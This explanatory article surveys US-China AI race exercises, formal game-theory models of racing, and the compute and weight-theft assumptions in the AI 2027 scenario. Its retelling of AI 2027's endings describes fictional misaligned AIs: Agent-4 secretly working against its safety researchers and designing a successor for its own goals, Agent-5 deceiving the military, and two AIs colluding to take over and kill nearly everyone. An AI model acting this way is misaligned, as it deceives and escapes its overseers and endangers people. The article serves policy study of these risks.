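# US-China race dynamics in AI scenario exercises: stolen model weights, unequal compute and what the games can show

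## What an AI race exercise is, and why weights and compute matter in it

An AI race exercise is a role-playing game or structured discussion in which people act out a contest between countries, nearly always the United States and China, to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Think tanks, university groups and forecasters organise these exercises for officials, legislators, researchers and company staff, and some publish accounts of what the players did. In a recurring storyline, China steals an unreleased American model but has less computing power than the United States to run and improve it.

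### One turn, step by step

In a hypothetical exercise, three teams sit at separate tables: the US government, the Chinese government and an American AI company. The facilitator opens a turn, which represents three months of 2028, with the news that the company has a new model that does most of the work of a junior research engineer and is keeping it in-house. The Chinese team also learns from a private note that its intelligence service knows about the model and thinks the company guards it poorly.

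The teams have ten minutes. The US team announces tighter limits on chip sales to China. The company uses the model for its own research and asks Washington for help with its electricity supply. The Chinese team announces a merger of the country's leading AI companies, then passes the facilitator a folded slip that reads "steal the model". The facilitator gives the attempt a one-in-three chance, so it succeeds on a die roll of five or six, and she rolls a five. She tells the Chinese team in private that it has the model, decides that the company will notice two weeks later, and starts the next turn with that discovery.

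This invented example illustrates most of the vocabulary. Every player has a role, here a seat in a government or a company. A turn is one round of decisions and represents a set period of time. The news item and the private note are injects, which are pieces of news that the organisers give the players and the players did not cause. The folded slip describes a secret action, which the other teams learn about only if the facilitator tells them. Adjudication means deciding the results of the players' actions, which the facilitator does by setting odds and rolling a die. A run is one group playing the whole exercise once, and an exercise may have many runs.

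Some games decide outcomes by a fixed rule, and others rely on the facilitator's judgement alone. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, used a fixed rule for a game about cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan. Each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten possible targets, including ports, freight rail and the software that plans shipments. Under the rule in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. The invented turn used a die, but the result still depended on the facilitator's judgement, because the facilitator chose the odds and nobody knows the true odds of such a theft. If the facilitator had chosen one in ten, the same teams would probably have faced a different second turn.

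The theft could also have been an inject, with the facilitator opening the game by announcing that China had the model. The organisers would then have chosen the theft themselves, so its success would not be evidence that a Chinese team would attempt it or that it would work.

### What different formats leave to the players

A written scenario has no players, so its writers decide every step, and readers can dispute those steps but not change them. The best-known one about a US-China race is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Its writers worked one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They later added a second ending from roughly the same premises. They say, though, that about 25 tabletop exercises informed the story.

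In a short decision game, players choose from a few fixed options. The CSIS game is close to this type, since its players mainly divided up tokens over three moves. People use these labels loosely. CSIS called its event a tabletop exercise, the House Committee on Homeland Security called it a war game in *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), and Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) used both terms.

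A tabletop exercise, in the usual sense, is a facilitated discussion in which people play roles and decide how to respond to an unfolding scenario. The research organisation RAND runs a compact version that it calls "Day After AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, although RAND's researchers stress that experts do not agree on a definition. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, set out the format:

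- Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. In the runs that Smith and colleagues describe, they play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.
- The story takes place 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the scenario states otherwise, politics and technology are much as they are today.
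- In the first turn an expert briefs the group on the crisis. The players ask questions, discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and recommend something to the President.
- In the second turn the crisis moves on, usually for the worse, and the group goes through the same steps. At the end the players look back on their first answers, and some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

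RAND's team writes both turns in advance. The players therefore control their diagnosis and their advice, but their advice does not steer the story.

Longer tabletop exercises leave more to the players. In Intelligence Rising, a game about AI futures from researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere, teams act for governments and AI developers. It usually has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The exercise developed around *AI 2027* takes six hours or more, according to a participant writing in *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*. The participant wanted outcomes to depend less on the game master's quick, improvised rulings. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, another player's account, describes about a dozen people around a table. One played the US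 President, one represented the entire AI safety community, and the writer played a rogue AI, a misaligned system that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

A multi-day wargame gives players the most freedom. Teams work in separate rooms, make their own plans, negotiate with each other and deal with the results over many moves, while a separate staff works out the consequences between sessions. These games are expensive, and the people whose decisions matter most can rarely spare several days. RAND's researchers kept their format light so that they could repeat it with many different groups, which works well for collecting a range of reactions but poorly for studying how a rivalry develops late in a long game.

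### Model weights and the three uses of compute

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware without paying to train it again. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the weights of a leading model are a file of several terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. This is why a game can treat the theft of a model that took years and billions of dollars to develop as a single event.

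Weight theft means copying a developer's unreleased weights without permission. A rival can also get a capable model by downloading an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. Or it can train its own model on the answers another model gives, a technique called distillation, which doesn't require access to the other model's weights.

Compute is the computing power available for AI work, which in practice comes from large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. AI companies use it mainly for three things. The first is training, which adjusts a new model's weights over weeks or months. The second is running copies of a finished model, and a company with twice as many chips can run roughly twice as many copies at the same speed. The third is experiments, in which researchers test new methods, often on small models, before using them in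 a large training run. A team short of chips tests fewer ideas or waits longer for each result.

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) estimated how a leading company might divide its compute at the end of 2027, when AI systems in the story do most of the research. He assigned about 35 percent to experiments, 20 percent to generating training data, and only 5 to 10 percent to running the AI researchers. Most of the rest went to training runs and outside customers. Dean warned that this part of the forecast depends heavily on the fast progress in the story. If these proportions are roughly right, a country with few chips could still run a fair number of stolen AI researchers, but it would struggle to carry out the experiments they proposed.

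### What a stolen model gives its holder

Immediately after a successful theft, both sides have the same model, and the Chinese programme has not had to pay for a training run. It can use the model to write software, search for weaknesses in computer networks or assist with research, just as the American company can. Its engineers still have to get the model working well on the chips they have, as DeepCent scrambles to do in *AI 2027*.

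The two sides then start work on the next model. The American company runs more copies of the current model as research assistants, tests more of their ideas, and has more chips for the next training run. The Chinese programme goes through the same stages with less compute at each, so it takes longer. If the next American model is also better at research, the American company starts the following round further ahead.

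Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't get the company's later improvements without stealing again. A second theft is likely to be harder, because a company that has noticed the first will tighten its security. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese leaders expect to get only one chance, so they have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one. The weights also don't include the training data, the training software or the staff's experience, although spies may obtain some of that separately.

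Stealing model weights can therefore close a gap at once, but unequal compute then reopens it. How quickly it reopens depends on such factors as how much research the model can do and how much a chip shortage slows that research. These can't be settled by verbal argument, so formal models assign numbers to them.

The argument also applies less well outside a race to build ever better models. A government that wants to disrupt an opponent's ports for a week needs a model that is good enough now, and may not care who builds the next one. The House committee described the CSIS game in these terms, as an exercise on what follows if China obtains "Mythos-level" AI, a reference to a model from the American company Anthropic.

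### Chip export controls and Taiwan

American export controls restrict the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and are the main reason so many scenarios give China less compute. Representative Brian Mast, who supports the controls, said in remarks published by Senator Banks's office (2026) that compute sold for civil use in China would also serve its military. He and Banks had each proposed stricter rules, but neither bill had become law by late June 2026. Some restricted goods still get through. In April 2025, Dean forecast that China would keep about 12 percent of the world's AI compute through 2027, assuming weak enforcement and a good deal of smuggling.

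Controls and theft may be connected. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood argued that China's shortages of capital, talent and semiconductors push it towards illegitimate means of competing. He was arguing for a tougher American response, so this is one side's reading of Chinese motives. If he is right, the shortage of semiconductors gives China a stronger reason to steal a model, even though it also limits what China can do with one.

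Taiwan matters because the American side depends on it too. American firms design most of the leading AI chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them, mostly on the island. Dean put TSMC's share of its part of the market at about 90 percent. A blockade or an invasion could cut off American companies' supply of new chips, though the chips already in their data centres would keep running. Scenario writers can therefore give China a second way to narrow the gap, by slowing the United States. In *AI 2027*, Communist Party officials discuss both a blockade and an invasion for this reason.

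### The exercises compared

RAND has played many more games than it has written up. In October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, reported on six runs of the scenario Two Moonshots, and Smith and colleagues reported on four runs of Robot Insurgency, in which rogue AI agents attack American infrastructure. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, covered ten runs of a third scenario, Viral Uplift, with 119 participants. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND's European branch and its partners took the format to three governments. The main record of Intelligence Rising is a study by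 Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues that draws on the experience of its facilitators.

| Exercise and organiser | Who plays | China's part | Theft and compute | Runs published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* exercises, AI Futures Project | About a dozen people, in roles that include the US President and a rogue AI | A player's role | Both in the written scenario; compute shares also in the games | About 25, according to *AI 2027* |
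| Intelligence Rising, researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere | Usually 4 to 12 people, as governments and AI developers | A team | Left to the teams' moves | 43, pooled by Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
| Two Moonshots, RAND | People in the roles of senior US officials | An inject: a $200 billion programme to reach AGI | Neither is in the premise | 6, in Predd and colleagues |
| Robot Insurgency, RAND | Current and former US officials and analysts, as the Principals Committee | No team; a suspect in the first turn | Neither is in the premise | 4, in Smith and colleagues |
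| European exercises, RAND Europe and partners | 15 to 20 senior officials per run, as Cabinet members | No team | No theft; an open-weight model arrives in the second turn | 3, in Shamir and colleagues |
| Red Kraken, CSIS | Members of two House committees, as Washington | An AI agent plays Beijing | Chinese access to Mythos-level AI is a premise; tokens stand for resources in general | 1, in CSIS |

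## Formal models of the race, and what theft changes when compute is unequal

A formal model of an AI race represents each country with a few numbers and calculates which choice would give it the best outcome. It has no human players, and the same numbers always give the same answer, so a reader can change one assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds.

### RAND's two-country model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, reduce the race to one choice. Two countries decide once, at the same moment and without knowing what the other will do. Each either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates, which means shifting resources from reducing risk to gaining speed. Exactly one of them then develops AGI, here meaning technology that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military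 importance. Four numbers settle the rest:

- A is the value of developing AGI first.
- B is what the other country gets from adopting AGI afterwards. The first-mover advantage is A − B.
- x is the chance that a country which holds back alone still gets there first. It is below one half. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost of the added danger, such as misuse, loss of control over the AI or a war between great powers. Both countries pay it if either one accelerates.

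Suppose that A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.2. (The report requires B to be above zero, so this is a limiting case that keeps the arithmetic simple.) One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Choices | Formula | If c = 20 | If c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.5A + 0.5B | 50 | 50 |
| It accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 60 | 40 |
| It holds back alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 0 | −20 |
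| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 30 | 10 |

When c is 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, getting 60 instead of 50 if the other holds back and 30 instead of 0 if the other accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 30, although each would get 50 if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each country gains by breaking it.

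When c is 40, the two countries are in a coordination game, where each does best by matching the other. Holding back is better if the rival holds back (50 against 40), and accelerating is better if the rival accelerates (10 against −20). Both holding back and both accelerating are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning neither country can gain by changing its choice alone.

The switch comes where (0.5 − x)(A − B) equals c (derivation in the report's appendix). The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival holds back. In this example, that is 0.3 × 100 = 30.

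A high c doesn't guarantee restraint. If the rival accelerates, both countries lose c anyway, so a country that holds back gives up 30 for nothing. The payoffs imply that a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 30 divided by c. The report doesn't calculate this threshold, which is 75 percent when c is 40 and 50 percent when c is 60. The need for such trust is a good reason for the report's emphasis on verification, which would let each country check what the other is doing.

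### Repeated rounds and sabotage

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. The probability that it doesn't arrive in a given round is p, and until it does, the countries collect smaller returns from ordinary AI progress. In the dilemma above, with c at 20 and each country sticking to one strategy, mutual restraint is stable at a p of 0.9 if it returns at least about 1.1 units more per round than accelerating alone would. At a p of 0.5, it has to return at least 10 units more. Restraint is easier to keep up while AGI seems far off, but many exercises are set close to its arrival.

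*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a second RAND paper, models a race in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the first, one-round game, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might make possible, repeated rounds, and preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation to stop the technology from spreading becomes possible once the model includes dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse or misaligned AI.

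Repetition can therefore help in one RAND paper and hurt in the other, depending on what the countries can do to each other between rounds. Whether governments should rely on such threats is a separate dispute. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes restraint, mutual assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war.

### What rivals know about each other

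*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model, which focuses on how careful the racers are. It assumes that several teams are competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

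Suppose that everyone's capability is public, enmity is 1, and the leader is ahead by 0.4. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can overtake it by dropping to just under 0.1. The runner-up would then have about a 10 percent chance of success, which it prefers to losing. The leader has to cut its own safety to 0.4 before the runner-up has nothing to gain by overtaking it. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

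The formulas also show how information changes the danger. With two teams, and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.5, the chance of disaster is:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 25% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when neither side knows its own position or its rival's. Compared with knowing only one's own position, knowing both raises the risk slightly between bitter enemies and lowers it slightly between milder ones. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found a similar split in a later model. States that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder.

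Stealing the leader's weights changes both the gap and what the rivals know about it. The thief learns exactly how good the leader's model is, and a leader that detects the theft knows its rival is now close behind. If the theft cuts the lead in the example from 0.4 to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 90 percent. The model is deliberately simple, so only the direction of this change, not the percentages, is worth applying to real governments.

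### The same model on one-sixth of the compute

None of these models includes compute. The following calculation is this reference's own and is only an illustration.

In a hypothetical race, the weaker side has just stolen the stronger side's model, so both have the same one. The stronger side has six times as much compute, and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it works √6, or about 2.45, times as fast. While it makes 12 months of progress, the weaker side makes 12 ÷ 2.45, or about 4.9 months. A year after the theft, the gap is back to about 7 months of progress, unless the weaker side has stolen again.

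The square root stands for diminishing returns. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, makes the same assumption in a model of a leader and a follower, where four times the compute doubles the pace of research. Gan lists this as an assumption and not as a measurement. Mathematically it means raising compute to the power of one half, and other exponents give very different answers:

| Exponent | Stronger side's speed advantage | Weaker side's progress in 12 months | Gap after 12 months |
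|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 12.0 months | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 times | 7.7 months | 4.3 months |
| 0.5 | 2.4 times | 4.9 months | 7.1 months |
| 0.75 | 3.8 times | 3.1 months | 8.9 months |
| 1 | 6 times | 2.0 months | 10.0 months |

An exponent of 0 means that extra compute doesn't speed up research, and an exponent of 1 means that doubling compute doubles its speed. The compute ratio matters less than the exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, raising the ratio from 3:1 to 12:1 widens the gap from 5.1 months to 8.5 months. *AI 2027* makes its own assumptions about the exponent and the ratio.

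The 7-month gap is measured at the stronger side's pace. At its own pace, the weaker side would need about 17 more months to reach its rival's current position. The theft still has lasting value. If the weaker side was six months behind beforehand, the gap returns to six months about ten months after the theft, but without the theft it would be about twelve months by then. If the weaker side could steal every six months, the gap would stay below 3.6 months.

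The calculation leaves out diffusion, Gan's term for learning from the leader by other means. In Gan's example, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. With diffusion included, the gap after a year is about 4 months instead of 7, and it never exceeds about 5.6. Gan didn't measure this rate either, but chose it to make the model match a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, in which a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped.

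Another omission works in the opposite direction. In Gan's model, research with the same compute becomes ten times as fast as AI advances from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing the best human scientists, which favours whichever side is ahead.

Gan also compares ways to slow a follower. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which represents hardware restrictions, lengthens the catch-up from twelve months to 13.3. Halving diffusion, which represents better protection of algorithms, lengthens it to 14.9 months. Gan leaves out the cost and difficulty of each policy, so these results don't show which is the better choice. Diffusion is also gradual, unlike weight theft.

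### Does the prospect of theft discourage racing?

RAND's model doesn't include theft, and strictly it can't, since only one country ever develops AGI. The nearest equivalent is to raise B, because a country that can copy the winner's model loses less by coming second and so has less reason to rush. In the example with c at 20, the gain from accelerating falls from 30 to 15 when B rises from 0 to 50, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game.

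*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, includes a payoff table in which a country that races alone gets 3 units, the same as it would get if neither country raced. They point out that an attacker can destroy much of a lead with operations less ambitious than stealing the weights. They also accept that AI might help developers defend themselves reliably, which would restore some of the reward for racing.

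*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, describes a dilemma for Washington. China may keep pace with an American superintelligence project through espionage, or attack the project if espionage fails. The compute calculation weakens the first half of this argument, because one theft lets China catch up but not keep pace. To stay level, China would have to steal repeatedly or get more chips, unless extra compute does little for research.

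The effect on safety is harder to predict. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead makes the leader less careful. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models a technology leader and a laggard, the shared risk between close and highly adversarial rivals can fall if the laggard catches up. *The IAEA Solution* considers a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, that bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow. A successful theft could push the gap out of that range, and a laggard that expects to steal has less reason to accept the bargain.

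### Where the models are weakest

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge most of their model's limits. The most serious one for a race with unequal compute is that the model treats the two countries as equals. They have an even chance of winning when both choose the same pace, but a country with six times the compute presumably has a better one. Suppose its chance is 90 percent while both hold back. Accelerating could then add at most 10 percentage points, worth 10 units, which is less than a 20-unit loss from danger. The leader would prefer to hold back as long as its rival did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), whose model has a frontrunner, also concludes that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

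The countries may also disagree about the danger, and one government's low estimate is enough to start the race. If one puts c at 20 and the other at 40, the first accelerates whatever the other does. The second prefers mutual restraint, but it sees this and accelerates too.

Models with only two players leave out companies and other states. RAND's model assumes that governments direct their firms, so it can't represent a company that refuses an order or hides a theft from Washington. More competitors can also make a race more dangerous. When enmity is 1 and every team's capability is public, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 52 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 75 percent for five.

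A model with a single simultaneous decision doesn't fit theft well either, because the victim can respond only after finding out. Gan's model does track time. In it, if both countries pause their AI research but keep adding chips, a follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up, while one that cheats two years later needs only 5.7 months.

Nobody can measure the payoffs in these models. In the worked example, a danger cost of 29 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 31 gives a coordination game, and no government could determine from data which figure is right. Officials in crisis exercises have disagreed even about whether moving first brings much advantage. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values the paper assigns to national survival and strategic control, and the results are sensitive to such inputs. If the leader expects 55 percent of the control in an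 open race instead of 50, Gan's pause agreement can survive until about month 11 instead of month 19.

### What people add

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simple race. The researchers predicted that the level of risk would affect how often players chose unsafe development, and that players' general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Unsafe choices didn't differ significantly between versions with a maximum risk of 0.6 and 0.9. Players' choices depended instead on whether they were behind and how the race had gone so far. In RAND's model, by contrast, a large enough rise in c makes restraint stable.

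This game was abstract, and officials might behave differently, but it still suggests watching how people react when they fall behind. The weaker side is in that position in a race with unequal compute, and so is the stronger side when it discovers a theft.

In a tabletop exercise, players can make moves that no modeller listed. A Chinese team can steal the model, offer a treaty, threaten Taiwan or do nothing, and an American team that discovers a theft can hide it, retaliate or negotiate. The players also bring different beliefs about the danger and the prize, which RAND's model rules out. An exercise can record those beliefs, though it can't supply the true values of A or c. Before each turn, a facilitator could ask the players how likely the other side is to hold back. In the coordination game above, a player who answers below 75 percent should accelerate, even though both sides would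 be better off if neither did.

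## AI 2027 and the exercises run by its authors

The formal models don't settle how unequal the two sides' compute is or how much the inequality slows the weaker side. *AI 2027* gives numbers for both. The AI Futures Project, headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the story in April 2025 with supplements on compute, security and other subjects. The group also runs tabletop exercises about the same race, and about 25 of them informed the story. It invented the story's Chinese company, DeepCent, to avoid singling out a real one. A footnote lists DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba among the Chinese companies with strong AGI projects.

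### How the writers estimated China's compute

In AI 2027, China gets 12 percent of the world's AI compute by buying older chips, smuggling in banned ones and making its own, which are about three years behind the best chips American firms get from Taiwan.

The compute supplement shows how the group arrives at such figures. Dean counts compute in H100s, the Nvidia chip that was standard for AI in 2024. He expected the world's total to grow from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25 times a year. He estimated that chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year, continuing a historical trend. He also estimated that chip production would grow 1.65 times a year, limited by supplies of advanced packaging and fast memory.

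For China's share, Dean started with who owns the chips:

- At the end of 2024, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu owned about 9 percent of the world's total.
- Owners outside the United States and China had another 9 percent. Much of this was in Malaysia and Singapore, so Dean assigned half of it to Chinese users, which brought China to about 14 percent.
- By the end of 2027, he expected the four companies to slip to 8 percent and the owners in other countries to 5 percent. The same rule would give China only 10.5 percent. Dean put the figure at about 13 percent, since he expected smuggled chips to reach other Chinese organisations as well.

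China's share of the world's compute therefore hardly changes, but China devotes much more of its compute to developing AGI. Dean estimated that proportion at 20 percent at the end of 2024 (in one place he gives 40) and 90 percent at the end of 2027. This raises the Chinese AGI effort from about 3 percent of the world's compute to 12 percent. Because the world total also grows, the compute behind that effort rises from roughly 250,000 units to 12 million.

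In the story, China's General Secretary, who had distrusted software companies, commits to AI in mid-2026 and begins to nationalise AI research. The best researchers gradually merge into a collective under DeepCent. China builds a new data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant, in the Centralized Development Zone, and sends more than 80 percent of its new chips there. As a result, DeepCent uses almost all of the country's AI compute by August 2027.

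The United States has far more compute than China, but it is divided among several companies. In that same month, American companies together have 70 percent of the world's compute and China has 10 percent, but OpenBrain alone has only 20 percent. OpenBrain therefore has twice the compute of the leading Chinese project, while American companies together have seven times as much as China. *Why America Wins*, a follow-up post from the AI Futures Project, gives slightly different figures: 15 percent of the world's compute for China, including 10 percent for the Chinese project, and 15 to 20 percent for the American leader. It describes the American lead as modest.

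Dean labelled these estimates "uncertain but informed", and people have since disputed them from both directions. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum post about a large Chinese computing system, objects that the forecast almost entirely ignores Chinese chip production. A defender of the forecast replied that it does count domestic chips, that the Huawei system was only about half as cost-efficient as what American companies could buy, and that those companies were investing four to five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, by contrast, estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading chips at the end of 2025, well below Dean's 9 percent for the four largest companies a year earlier.

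### From the theft to a two-month lead

AI 2027 measures research speed with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with its AI systems as it would in three weeks without them. The multiplier leaves out growth in compute, which the scenario's authors think accounts for the other half of AI progress. With a multiplier of 10, overall progress is therefore about five times as fast.

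In AI 2027, stealing OpenBrain's best model, Agent-1, in early 2026 would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50 percent. A year later, its successor, Agent-2, triples OpenBrain's research pace. China would therefore gain more by waiting to steal the weights, as long as OpenBrain's security doesn't improve first.

AI 2027 describes that security using a RAND scale that runs up to level 5. A company at level 2 can withstand low-priority attacks by capable hackers, and one at level 3 can withstand insiders and the best criminal groups. Only levels 4 and 5 are meant for attacks by states. OpenBrain is at level 3 when the theft happens and reaches levels 4 and 5 only afterwards. In its summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project forecasts more generally that no American AI project is on track to be secure against theft by a state by 2027. The security supplement explains the reasoning.

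In February 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the US government. Officials are most interested in its hacking ability. The President decides against nationalising the company and adds security requirements to its Department of Defense contract. Chinese intelligence steals Agent-2's weights before the requirements have any effect. OpenBrain notices the theft and tells the White House, which places military and intelligence staff on the company's security team.

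The President also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. By then 40 percent of China's AI compute is in the Centralized Development Zone, which has no outside network connections, and the attacks do little immediate damage. Both countries move forces towards Taiwan. Russia also tries to steal the model and fails. Its spies regularly obtain algorithmic secrets, but these are of little use to a country without a serious AGI project of its own.

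| Date in the story | OpenBrain | DeepCent | How far behind DeepCent is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Agent-1 is its best model | Short of compute | About six months |
| February 2027 | Agent-2, multiplier of 3 | Steals Agent-2 | Level, once it can run the model well |
| August 2027 | Multiplier of 25, 20% of world compute | Multiplier of 10, 10% of world compute | Two months |
| November 2027, race ending | Puts Agent-5 to work | Its government asks for a pause | Three months |
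| December 2027, slowdown ending | Has gone back to a safer model, 50% of world compute | 10% of world compute | Roughly level |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | Multiplier of 200 | Multiplier of 150 | Close behind |

Six months after the theft, DeepCent has adapted and further trained the stolen model but is progressing at only half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. It is still only two months behind, which is roughly consistent with that pace because OpenBrain's research keeps accelerating. OpenBrain's research multiplier is 3 at the start of the year, 4 in March, 10 in June and 25 in August. If the multiplier rises linearly between those dates, OpenBrain does about 60 months' worth of ordinary research between February and August, including 35 months' worth in the last two calendar months. A rival two months behind would have done the other 25, or about 40 percent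 of the total.

They also show how much the writers think compute matters. DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and works at half its pace, so research speed is roughly proportional to compute. This corresponds to an exponent of 1 in the earlier calculation. With an exponent of 0.5, DeepCent would work at about 70 percent of OpenBrain's pace. Part of the shortfall arises because a programme that falls behind also has weaker AIs to help with its research. But the AI Futures Project also assumes proportionality in a passage on checking treaty compliance, where it supposes that a hidden data centre with 5 percent of the earlier compute would do research about 5 percent as fast.

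In August, the United States tightens its chip controls and catches the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain, so DeepCent has to train its own models from then on. Some officials in Beijing want to make a second attempt to steal the weights, and others want action against Taiwan, which still makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. The Pentagon draws up plans for strikes on Chinese data centres. China also approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success.

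### How the rivalry shapes both endings

In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that the company's newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. They ask the company to stop using it until they know more. Executives answer that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials then votes. The scenario has two endings, one for each result, and the vote is 6 to 4 in both.

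The theft has its largest effect on the committee's decision about whether to pause Agent-4. China was six months behind in mid-2026 and losing ground on algorithms, so without the stolen Agent-2 it would probably have been more than six months behind in September 2027. The committee could then have paused Agent-4 for a few months and kept the US lead. China never takes the lead in the race ending, even with the stolen model, but the theft makes the Americans think caution could lose them theirs.

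In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve its own goals. By November DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary fears that the United States could use advanced AI to overthrow his government, and his experts have persuaded him that the AI systems may be misaligned. According to the AI Futures Project, he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while winning, and he rejects the offer.

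In 2028, Agent-5 tells the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and China's AI tells its own side the same about the United States. Both countries hand over factories and weapons programmes to AI. In 2029 they agree to end the arms race by replacing their AI systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. The agreement is a trick, because the two misaligned systems have already made a deal with each other. Consensus-1 inherits their goals and kills nearly everyone in 2030.

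In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, a model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up. In response, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to have the five next-largest American AI developers sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share.

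China again wants a mutual slowdown and considers war if it can't get one. Engineers on both sides have worked on ways to verify a deal, but neither government wants to look weak or fully trusts the methods, so they reach no agreement. By February 2028, OpenBrain is ahead again, and its cyberattacks are cutting Chinese progress by 40 percent. DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind, so the Chinese government adopts a quick fix. In the end the United States, whose superintelligence is loyal to the committee, promises China's misaligned superintelligence resources in deep space in return for its cooperation.

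The August and February figures suggest that the writers didn't apply a single rule for compute. A 2 to 1 compute advantage goes with multipliers of 25 and 10, while a 5 to 1 advantage goes with 200 and 150. Some of this is because OpenBrain has only just made up its lost ground in February, but readers still shouldn't treat the multipliers as results from one consistent model.

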